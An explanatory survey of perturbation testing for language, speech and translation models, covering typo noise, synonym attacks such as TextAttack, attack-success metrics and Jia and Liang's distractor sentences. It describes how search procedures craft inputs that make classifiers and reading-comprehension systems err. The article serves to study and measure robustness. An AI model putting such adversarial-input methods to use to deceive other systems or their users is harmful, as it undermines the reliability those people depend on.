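# Testing language and speech models with altered inputs: from synthetic noise to breaking examples

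## What a perturbation test is and how its results are measured

A perturbation test measures how a language or speech model's performance changes when researchers alter its inputs in a controlled way. In an ordinary evaluation, researchers run the model on sentences or recordings whose correct answers they know and report its accuracy, the share of items it gets right. They learn little from this about how the model would handle inputs unlike those in the collection, such as a mistyped word or an unfamiliar phrasing, and two models with the same accuracy may rely on quite different features of the text. In a perturbation test, they make a small change (the perturbation) to each of the same items, run the model again, and compare the result with the score on the original, or clean, inputs. Researchers have used this method to test translation systems, reading-comprehension systems, speech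 recognisers and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots.

### Three changes to one sentence

Take a sentiment classifier, a model that reads a film review and labels it positive or negative, and give it the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor". The correct label is positive. Now change the sentence in three ways:

- "Perfect perfromance by the actor" (a typing error)
- "Spotless performance by the actor" (a synonym)
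- "Dreadful performance by the actor" (a one-word change that reverses the verdict)

The typing error and the synonym are label-preserving changes because the correct answer is still "positive". Putting in "dreadful" is label-changing because this small edit makes "negative" the correct answer. The synonym example comes from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software toolkit for attacking text models. In the example, the toolkit fools a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from Google. The classifier rated the original sentence positive with 99% confidence and the "spotless" version negative with 100%.

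Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. Replacing "actor" with "actress" changes what a review says but not whether it is favourable. A change that keeps the meaning can also alter the label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" would keep a passage's meaning but alter the correct answer.

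A model is oversensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer does not, as with "spotless". It is overstable if its answer stays the same when a relevant difference should have changed it, as when a classifier still calls the "dreadful" review positive. Both terms come from Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. A test that uses only label-preserving changes can't detect overstability, so a classifier that answered "positive" to everything would pass it.

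Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested for both problems in a system that answers technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. Their label-preserving edits included swapped neighbouring words ("I don't want to you go") and paraphrases. Their label-changing edits added a negation or substituted an antonym, so that "You need to install Ubuntu" became "You need to uninstall Ubuntu". They scored replies by how well the technical verbs matched those in the original human reply. The system scored only 5.94 out of 100 on clean inputs. Machine-written paraphrases lowered the score to 4.25, a sign of oversensitivity. Adding a negation should also have lowered the score, since the original reply no longer fitted, but the system scored 6.06, not significantly different from its score on clean inputs.

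### Who or what chooses the change

A program can alter a test sentence without taking account of the model under test. It can swap two neighbouring letters picked at random, apply a fixed rule such as negating the main verb of every sentence, or replace words using a list of synonyms or of mistakes that people really made. The same typing error can come from more than one of these methods.

A search uses the model's responses to choose which changes to make. Morris and colleagues break an attack in their TextAttack toolkit into four parts: a goal (say, any wrong label), constraints on what counts as an acceptable change, a transformation that generates candidates, and a search method that tries candidates on the model and keeps the promising ones. To attack "Perfect performance by the actor", such a program might try "ideal" and "flawless" in place of "Perfect", check how the classifier's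 confidence changes, and stop when "spotless" changes the label. The result is an adversarial example, an input that someone chose or built because it makes a model err. People can also make adversarial examples by hand, and TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out that inputs written from scratch to fool a model count as well.

Whether errors are placed at random or by a search matters because most small changes do no harm and a few do a lot. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, found that typing errors in informative words hurt BERT more than errors elsewhere. A random error will often land on a word the classifier barely uses, whereas a search targets the word that most affects the result. Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, let a search choose a single letter swap per sentence, and the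 accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier fell from 90.3% to 64.1%. That drop measures the effect of the most damaging swap the search could find in each sentence, not the effect of an ordinary typing error.

How well a search works depends partly on its access to the model. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, give the usual distinction between white-box attacks, which have full access to the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box attacks, which do not. A white-box attack can calculate which change to the input would raise the model's error fastest, while a black-box attack has to submit altered inputs and observe the outputs. Many black-box attacks use the model's confidence scores after each attempt, but Xu and colleagues note that a more realistic attacker may get only the final label.

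### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a researcher has fixed which changes to allow, for instance every swap of two neighbouring letters inside a word. Write $h$ for the model, $x$ for a clean input and $y$ for its correct answer. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of all versions of $x$ that the allowed changes can produce, and let $r$ be a rule for drawing one of them at random. The changes are all label-preserving, so $y$ is the correct answer throughout. Average-case accuracy is

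$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{x' \sim r}\big(h(x') = y\big)\Big].$$

In words: pick an item, pick one allowed change to it at random, and ask how often the model is right. Worst-case accuracy is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x') = y \ \text{for every}\ x' \in \Delta(x)\}\Big],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. An item now counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every allowed change. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the same quantities as losses, with an item costing 1 in the worst case as soon as any allowed change produces an error.

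When both use the same set of changes, worst-case accuracy can never exceed average-case accuracy, because no item adds more to the worst-case count than to the average-case count. If the model answers an item correctly under every allowed change, the item adds 1 to both counts. If any change makes the model err, the item adds 0 to the worst-case count and adds to the average-case count the probability that the model answers correctly under a randomly drawn change, which is at least 0.

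Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. If a sentence has 40 possible letter swaps, all equally likely, and 2 of them cause an error, it contributes 0.95 to the average and nothing to the worst case. If every sentence in the test set were like this, the same model would have an average-case accuracy of 95% and a worst-case accuracy of zero. Robey and colleagues think a few rare changes are often responsible for bad worst-case results, and they propose an intermediate measure that counts an item as correct if no more than a chosen share of the changes cause an error. With that share set at 10%, the sentence with 40 swaps counts as correct, because only 5% of its swaps cause an error.

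The inequality requires the same set of changes on both sides. Randomly scrambling every word in a sentence may well do more damage than the most carefully chosen single synonym without contradicting it. In practice, a search seldom tries every change. If it fails to find a harmful one, one may still exist, so accuracy measured against a search is only an upper limit on true worst-case accuracy. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues ran two search methods under identical rules against one BERT film-review classifier. The quicker search succeeded on 91.1% of attempts, with an average of 77 queries to the model. The slower one succeeded on 95.0%, with an average of over 3,000.

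### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Two numbers summarise a search's results. Attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the search finds a change that makes the model err. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model answers correctly and for which the search finds no such change.

Suppose a classifier gets 180 of 200 sentences right, an accuracy of 90%. A program then puts one random typing error into each sentence, and 10 of the 180 correct answers become wrong. If the other 20 stay wrong, the model has 170 right out of 200, or 85%. Next, a search program tries the same kinds of typing error on each sentence, looking for one that makes the answer wrong. It succeeds on 90 of the 180, an attack success rate of 50%. The model still has 90 right out of 200, so its accuracy under attack is 45%. For at least 80 sentences, then, a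 harmful typing error existed but the random program didn't pick it.

The 85% figure, measured with random typing errors, estimates how well the classifier will cope with careless typists, provided those errors resemble the ones typists make. The 45% measured under attack is more relevant if the concern is people deliberately trying to get past the classifier.

TextAttack gives results for a misspelling attack on an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. The test used 200 film reviews, but the attack skipped the 43 that the model already misclassified. Successful attacks changed an average of 15.5% of the words, or about three in a review of typical length.

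| Quantity | Worked example | TextAttack's run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 180/200 = 90% | 157/200 = 78.5% |
| Attack success rate | 90/180 = 50% | 128/157 = 81.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 90/200 = 45% | 29/200 = 14.5% |

Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, so a reader can calculate any one of the three from the other two. The success rate alone doesn't show how accurate the model was before the attack. A classifier with 60% clean accuracy, for example, is only 30% accurate under an attack with a 50% success rate.

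Not all papers calculate the success rate the same way. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides the successful attacks by all the sampled texts, including those the model had already classified wrongly, which would lower the misspelling attack's 81.5% to 64%. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the original accuracy, which also gives 64 percentage points. In tests of chatbot safety, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that the meaning of "attack success rate" varies both between studies and within them.

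The rules about allowed changes can matter more than how the results are calculated. When Morris and colleagues required a synonym attack to preserve the original meaning and grammar more closely, its success rate against the same models dropped from over 80% to under 20%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rules of the search.

### Where the method and the term came from

People attacked text classifiers before researchers had a name for the practice. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of such attacks, traces them to spammers who began evading e-mail filters nearly twenty years earlier. The idea appears as a proposal for evaluating language models in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language* (2012), Noah Smith's write-up of a June 2012 talk. Smith, then at Carnegie Mellon University, was unhappy with the habit of scoring models by their agreement with human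 annotations. Some feared that years of reusing one annotated test set could lead a whole research community to fit its models to that set's quirks.

He suggested dividing the work among three roles. "John" selects real text that shows something interesting about language. "Zellig" corrupts it. "Claude" (after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and long before Anthropic used the name) receives the real and the corrupted version in random order and has to say which is the corrupted one. A person or a program can take any of the roles. The score over $N$ pairs is

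$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{z_n = y_n\},$$

where $y_n$ is the corrupted text and $z_n$ is Claude's choice, so $S$ is simply the share of pairs that Claude gets right. Guessing gives 50%. Claude wants a high score and Zellig a low one. Zellig could trivially hold Claude to 50% by handing back the original unchanged, so the corruption has to be worth detecting.

Smith's game differs somewhat from later perturbation tests because Claude's task is to spot the corruption, whereas a translation system under test only has to translate the input. But Smith had already seen that a corrupter's quality can be judged only relative to the models of the time. The same is true of adversarial examples, since next year's model may easily handle an input that makes this year's fail.

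The term "adversarial example" came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from an image that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to its pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. With white-box access and a standard optimisation procedure, they found a change that a person could hardly see for every network and image they tried. On handwritten digits, such changes brought accuracy down to 0%. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits barely legible, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Many of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to make them, an effect now known as transfer.

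A program can change a pixel's brightness by an amount too small for the eye to see, but text has no direct equivalent. A letter is either the same or different, so a reader who compares two different sentences can in principle always see the difference. One near exception is replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, which a reader won't notice but a computer treats as a different character. A language model converts words into lists of numbers, but changing those numbers slightly usually produces a list that matches no word. Xu and colleagues found that attacks that then substitute the nearest real word tend to produce word salad.

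Researchers have therefore settled for altering a letter or two, so that the text looks almost the same, or rewording it to keep the meaning, as in a paraphrase. Neither method guarantees that the correct answer stays the same, as a faint change to a picture of a panda does. Adding "not" to a review, for example, is a small change that can reverse the correct answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that only human judges can tell whether an altered sentence has kept its label.

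## Scrambled letters and typing errors in machine translation

Most people can read a sentence that starts "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy", an old internet joke about how little letter order matters. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether translation software can handle such text as well. Google Translate's English version of a German variant began "After being stubbornly defiant, it is clear to kenie Rlloe", and the rest was no better. A German speaker who didn't know the joke translated it without trouble.

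To measure the damage on a proper test set, they used BLEU, then the standard score for machine translation. BLEU counts how many of the words and short phrases in a machine's translation also occur in a human translation of the same sentence. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

### Three translation systems and five kinds of error

A system with a fixed list of whole words can do nothing with "nosie" except treat it as unknown. Belinkov and Bisk therefore chose three neural networks that have access to the letters inside a word, or at least to pieces of it:

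- char2char reads and writes text one character at a time.
- Nematus breaks rare words into common fragments, so a new word becomes a series of familiar pieces.
- charCNN keeps the word as its unit but calculates the numbers that represent it from its letters. It does this with 1,000 filters, small pattern detectors that slide along the word and cover six characters at a time.

They used pretrained char2char and Nematus models, which translate German and Czech into English. They trained charCNN themselves on transcripts of TED talks to translate French, German and Czech into English, and tested all three systems on other TED talks.

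Four of the five kinds of error were synthetic noise, which a program produced by rule. The fifth was natural noise, or errors that people had made.

| Kind of error | Rule | "noise" becomes | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | exchange two neighbouring letters, but not the first or last | nosie | all with four or more letters |
| Mid | shuffle every letter except the first and last | nisoe | all with four or more letters |
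| Rand | shuffle every letter | iones | all |
| Key | replace one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | noide | all |
| Natural | substitute a recorded misspelling | (depends on the table) | 40 to 51% |

Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of sentences with natural errors and their translations, so they built a table of misspellings. The French ones came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia and language learners' writing, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They replaced each word in the test set that appeared in the table with one of its recorded errors, picked at random. The table covered 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech.

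### Scores and doses

On clean French, charCNN scored 42.54. Its score fell to 10.52 with Swap, 9.71 with Mid, 8.26 with Key and 1.71 with Rand, and to 17.42 with natural errors. The ready-made systems were, if anything, more fragile. On clean German, Nematus nearly matched charCNN (34.22 against 34.79), but with Key errors Nematus fell to 0.61 and charCNN to 6.40.

These figures don't show that people's real mistakes do less harm than artificial ones, because the tests altered different shares of the words. Key puts an error into every word, while the natural errors reached only 41% of the French words, so the higher score may simply reflect the 59% that stayed intact. The natural test is also less realistic than its name suggests, because a program placed the real misspellings, and far more densely than most writers would.

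Ranking types of error by the harm they do requires testing them at the same rate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model from Google. They altered the sentences to be translated with random letter errors, simulated keyboard slips, or changes from Wikipedia's edit history. At one error for every ten words, the translation scores were almost identical (35.47, 35.35 and 35.20). At seven for every ten, the Wikipedia changes did the most harm (22.47), followed by the random errors (24.21) and the keyboard slips (29.68). Some Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which is worse than a misspelling, so these results don't prove that real misspellings are harder to translate than simulated ones. But they give no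 reason to think real misspellings are milder than random errors.

### Correcting, averaging and training on errors

Belinkov and Bisk tested whether running a spell-checker first would help Google Translate, accepting the first suggestion from Google's own spell-checker for each mistake. Natural errors had lowered the French score from 43.3 to 16.7, and correction raised it only to 21.4. The German score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 on clean text. The Czech score fell slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2. A Czech word can take many endings, and the spell-checker often offered a long list of them.

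Their next idea was a word representation that ignores the order of letters altogether. If $e(c)$ is the list of numbers that stands for the letter $c$, a word $w$ with letters $c_1, \dots, c_n$ gets the average

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i).$$

The meanChar model represents each word by the average of its letter embeddings. "Noise", "nosie" and "iones" have the same average, so scrambling a word's letters does not change the translation. The model scored 34.26 on French whether the letters were in order or not. That is about eight points below charCNN on clean text, because meanChar discards letter order, which is usually correct. Averaging did not protect against errors that change which letters a word contains, and meanChar scored 4.27 with Key errors and 12.58 with natural ones. It barely worked on Czech, scoring 3.73 even without errors.

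The last remedy was to train on noise. Belinkov and Bisk added errors to charCNN's training sentences, left the correct translations unchanged, and retrained the model. The French results follow, with the average taken over all six test conditions.

| Trained on | Average | Clean | Natural | Key | Rand | Mid | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 15.03 | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 1.71 | 9.71 | 10.52 |
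| Rand | 29.60 | 39.53 | 16.63 | 3.11 | 39.73 | 39.13 | 39.46 |
| Key | 19.10 | 38.49 | 16.86 | 38.88 | 1.08 | 8.69 | 10.56 |
| Natural | 15.54 | 28.77 | 36.00 | 6.61 | 1.03 | 8.39 | 12.45 |
| Rand + Key | 35.51 | 39.23 | 18.71 | 38.22 | 39.13 | 38.89 | 38.85 |
| Rand + Key + Natural | 35.70 | 36.97 | 31.77 | 35.25 | 36.64 | 36.65 | 36.92 |

Each model did well on the kinds of errors it was trained on. Training on fully scrambled words also helped with Swap and Mid, which are milder forms of scrambling, but otherwise training on one kind of error did not help with the others. For example, a model trained on keyboard errors did as badly on swapped letters as one trained on clean text.

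Training on a mix of Rand, Key and natural errors gave the best average score, 35.70, just above the 35.51 for Rand and Key alone. Rand and Key did well on average partly because three of the six conditions involve scrambling. Adding natural errors to the training data made a much larger difference on the natural-error test, raising the score from 18.71 to 31.77. That gain deserves some caution because the training and test errors came from the same table, so some of the test misspellings had also appeared in training.

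CharCNN learned to cope with scrambled words even though its filters respond to letters in a particular order. Belinkov and Bisk explained this by examining the filters' weights, which determine how much each of the six positions counts. After training on scrambled words, the weights were nearly equal across positions. A filter with equal weights just adds up the letters it covers, so the network had more or less learned the averaging that is built into meanChar. Training on keyboard or natural errors produced much more varied weights, and the mixed model's weights fell in between.

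### Missing letters and the gap between synthetic and natural errors

Belinkov and Bisk concluded that only training on natural errors prepares a model for natural errors. If so, developers would have to collect real misspellings separately for every language instead of relying on letter swaps, which they can generate without limit. Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) reported in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that training on synthetic errors also makes a model more robust to natural ones.

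They used the same collection of TED talks and largely the same sources of natural errors. Their model was a transformer, a newer type of network, and it also read words through letter filters. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of each of four errors: a deletion ("whle" for "whale"), an insertion ("wxhale"), a substitution ("whalz") or a swap ("wahle"). Natural errors appeared only in the test.

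| Into English from | Clean test, clean training | Natural errors, clean training | Natural errors, noisy training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.20 | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 39.61 | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
| Czech | 27.48 | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

On clean text the noisy training changed the score by less than one point in either direction.

Synthetic errors helped in Karpukhin and colleagues' experiment but not in Belinkov and Bisk's earlier one because the two teams trained on different kinds of errors. Karpukhin and colleagues removed one kind of error at a time from the German training mix. Removing swaps barely changed the score on natural errors (23.07), but removing deletions lowered it to 14.96, only about 2.5 points above training without noise. Belinkov and Bisk had used no deletions, and their German model trained on Rand and Key had gained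 about 1.6 points on natural errors, so the two experiments roughly agree about training without deletions.

Training on deletions matters partly because natural errors often leave out letters. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German natural errors by hand and found that 32% were omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren" or "Babysiter" for "Babysitter", but none of their synthetic noises left out a letter. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions also help because they change the distances between the remaining letters, which forces the filters to rely less on exact positions. Training with deletions alone gave 17.39, well short of the result with the full mix.

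Karpukhin and colleagues also left most words clean and generated new errors on every pass through the data, whereas Belinkov and Bisk made a single noisy copy with an error in every word that the rule allowed. These differences may help explain why the later model lost so little on clean text. They can't explain the effect of removing deletions, because Karpukhin and colleagues measured that within their own set-up.

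Even so, at least half of the loss remained. Another 34% of the German errors in Belinkov and Bisk's sample were phonetic, such as writing "Tud" for "Tut" because a final "d" and "t" sound alike in German. A program that changes letters at random will seldom produce such errors.

The drop in score also depends heavily on how many errors the text contains. The natural-error scores in the table all come from the highest error rate, with errors in 25 to 54% of the words. When only 2.4% of the German words contained an error, the model trained on clean text lost 1.5 points, and training on noisy text recovered 0.2 points.

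### Reddit posts

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their model on MTNT, a test set of Reddit posts with professional translations. Any errors in the posts are the posters' own, left where they made them. Noisy training barely changed the scores, which went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English.

A low rate of misspelling probably explains much of this. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in MTNT contain a spelling error. Noisy training had added only 0.2 points on the German TED talks, where the rate was similar. Reddit is hard to translate mostly because of slang, new names, emoticons and deliberate short forms such as "catho" for "catholique", which drops half the letters and doesn't resemble any random typing error.

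Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate more of this. They started with a French-to-English system trained on European Parliament debates, which scored 14.42 on MTNT. They then trained it further on 100,000 sentences into which a program had inserted misspellings, stray words, swear words and emoticons, at rates modelled on MTNT. The score fell to 13.53, and the sentences with randomly placed swear words did not read like Reddit comments.

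Vaibhav and colleagues got a better result with a less direct method. They translated 100,000 French sentences into English and back using systems trained on both TED talks and MTNT, with a tag to make the output resemble MTNT. Training on the resulting rough, informal French raised the score to 20.49. However, the systems that produced this text had learned from real Reddit posts, so the new model indirectly gained some of that knowledge. Training directly on about 20,000 real MTNT sentence pairs gave 23.74, and combining the two methods gave 25.75.

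### Large pretrained translators

The systems described so far were fairly small networks, most of them trained for a single language pair. Peters and Martins tested whether the much larger models that have since replaced them have the same weakness. They took FLORES-200, a standard set of sentences for translation, and added one error per word to between 10% and 100% of the words. Each error was a swap of two letters, a dropped letter, a doubled letter or a letter from a neighbouring key. They tested English paired with each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions.

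The models were OPUS, a family of conventional translators that each handle one language pair and have 74 to 235 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network); NLLB, a 3.3-billion-parameter translator for 202 languages; Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. OPUS represents the older generation, so old and new models can be compared without relying on scores from 2017.

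To score the translations they used COMET, a neural network that judges quality from the source sentence, the translation and a human reference. For each model they then fitted a straight line to the decline,

$$\text{COMET}(p) - \text{COMET}(0) \approx \beta p,$$

where $p$ is the share of words with an error. The slope $\beta$ estimates how many points the model would lose if every word had one. For English into French:

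| Model | Clean score | Slope, swap | Slope, dropped letter | Slope, doubled letter | Slope, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

On clean text, the best and worst models differ by only about one point. When letters are swapped in every word, OPUS loses 71 points and GPT-3.5 loses 4. Older models also lose more than newer ones in the other languages, although GPT-3.5 is much weaker on Korean: swapping letters lowers its score by about 21 points when it translates from Korean into English.

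Nobody had designed the open models among these to resist typing errors, and Peters and Martins could not say for certain why they did. Neither size nor the number of languages is enough to explain it. M2M, a multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters, suffered from swaps nearly as badly as OPUS, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion did about as well as the full-sized one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the resistance comes from the training text, because text collected from the web contains many typing errors. Their Gemma result fits this explanation, since keyboard slips did less harm than random errors at the higher noise levels, but they didn't test it directly.

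Peters and Martins also noticed that as they added swaps to French sentences, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English while the translations became less accurate. Fluent mistranslations give no warning to readers who can't check the original. In 2017, Nematus's errors were easier to see because it copied strings like "Buhcstbaen" straight into its English.

The models ranked in the same order on MTNT as on the synthetic errors, with OPUS last and GPT-3.5 first. But MTNT has no corrected version of its posts, so the newer models may have done better only because they translate slang better. Peters and Martins therefore turned to MultiLexNorm, a collection of mostly tweets, each paired with a manually corrected version. They translated both versions and compared the translations using an automatic quality score that needs no reference translation. From English into German, the score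 was lower for the uncorrected text by 6.54 points with OPUS, 2.73 with NLLB, 1.74 with Tower and 1.15 with GPT-3.5. The newer models' advantage thus extends to spellings that people really use, at least as measured by this automatic score.

Spell-checking has become much less useful. A neural spelling corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points when at least half the English words had errors, but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On the Reddit posts, correction lowered every model's score by at least a point, because the posts had few errors and the corrector sometimes changed correct words.

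Newer tests by Zhao and colleagues show that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Errors still lowered translation scores in their tests of 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. (A later section covers their tests of typing errors in benchmark questions.) Gemma models coped better when translating from English than into it, presumably because the errors were then in English, the most common language in their training data. Tower shows the same pattern in Peters and Martins' results, where swaps lowered its score by 18.70 points from English into French and by 27.64 points from French into English.

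### Typing errors inside the model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments rather than individual letters. Each layer of the network then recalculates a list of numbers for every token. A typing error usually changes how a word is split. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, while the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to youth.

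Models can recover words that have been split into unusual tokens when the spelling is correct. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes tests in which models received correctly spelled text split into single characters. The whole words could still be decoded from the models' internal activations at the positions of their letters. This recovery happened in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B and in two stages in Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

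Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, examined when this tolerance develops. They took saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from successive points in its training and gave each copy programming problems in three forms: as written, with the same characters cut into different tokens, and with typing errors. They measured how far each change shifted the model's internal numbers at the last token of the problem. Both changes caused a large average shift in the early copies. As training went on, the shift shrank in every reported layer except the last, where it grew. Nobody had trained the model specifically to tolerate typing errors, so the result supports the view that ordinary training on a large body of text produces some tolerance of them.

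Tsuji and colleagues searched for the parts of the network that do the repair. They asked models to name a word from its definition ("a young swan" for "cygnet") and inserted a stray character into an important word of the definition. For each neuron $n$, a single unit in the network, they calculated

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\big),$$

where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activity. "Split" is the correctly spelled text, cut into as many tokens as the mistyped version. A high $\Delta_n$ therefore marks a neuron that responds to the error itself and not just to the extra tokens. The top 0.5% included many in the middle layers of all the models. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late ones.

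The researchers then switched these neurons off. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy on mistyped definitions fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons did no harm. But accuracy on clean definitions fell more, from 100% to 84%. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons are also involved in processing ordinary text.

It is hard to measure how an error spreads from layer to layer, partly because the same error rate can mean different things for different kinds of change. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of change in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At a rate of 5%, keyboard errors changed about half of the text the model then generated (a score of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1), while replacing tokens at random changed much less (0.18). But the 5% refers to characters for keyboard errors and to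 tokens for random replacement. If each letter has a 5% chance of an error, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one.

Keyboard errors and random characters also appeared to cause the greatest disruption inside the network. But Chan and colleagues compared the internal numbers position by position, and an extra token early in a sentence shifts every later token by one. The same position may then hold different words in the original and mistyped text, so some of the measured disruption comes from comparing the wrong words.

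## Distracting sentences in reading comprehension and arithmetic

Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* adds one sentence to the end of a passage. The sentence is a distractor, meaning that it looks relevant but does not affect the correct answer. Unlike a typing error, it leaves the original words intact.

They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a word or phrase in the paragraph, so a system only has to find the right stretch of text. SQuAD's usual score, F1, gives partial credit. If $P$ is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the system includes, then

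$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system replies "quarterback John Elway", $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.8, or 80 out of 100.

### How AddSent builds a distractor

One SQuAD paragraph describes Peyton Manning as the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, a record previously held by John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" AddSent, Jia and Liang's main method, turns this question into a distractor in four steps.

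1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here 38 becomes 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII becomes Champ Bowl XXXIV.
2. The program invents an answer of the same type as the real one. It has a fixed false answer for each of 26 types, and for a person it uses "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement.
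4. Five crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) each correct the statement's grammar. Three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

The finished sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." When Jia and Liang appended it to the paragraph, the answer from the BiDAF Ensemble model changed from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

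The correction step leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. It is therefore a small black-box search, and it measures worst-case performance over the approved sentences. AddOneSent picks one of them at random without testing it on the model, so it measures average-case performance.

AddAny doesn't require the added words to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 score the most. The result is gibberish that repeats words from the question. The search takes many queries and requires access to the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

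### Scores for models and people

Jia and Liang ran AddSent and AddOneSent on sixteen published models, twelve of which they had not used while developing the method. They also gave the questions to crowdworkers.

| Test | Average F1, sixteen models | F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The 13-point drop for people on AddSent overstates how far the distractors mislead them. AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of a paragraph, and a different group of people answered each version. Even if all five groups saw the same unaltered paragraph, one of them might well answer wrongly. The 3.4-point drop on AddOneSent is a fairer measure. When people went wrong on AddSent after getting the original right, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for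 the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely.

AddAny lowered the average score of those four models from 75.7 to 6.7, but its word strings worked mainly against the model they were built for. Strings that lowered BiDAF Ensemble's score to 2.7 left the two Match-LSTM models, which have a different design, at about 50. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Those chosen to defeat BiDAF Ensemble lowered the Match-LSTM models' scores to about 33.

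### Why this counts as overstability

Jia and Liang attribute these failures to overstability, meaning that the model treats sentences alike when they differ in a way that matters. For example, if the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" would answer it, but "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" does not. An overstable model accepts either sentence as an answer. The failures can at first look like oversensitivity, because the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same.

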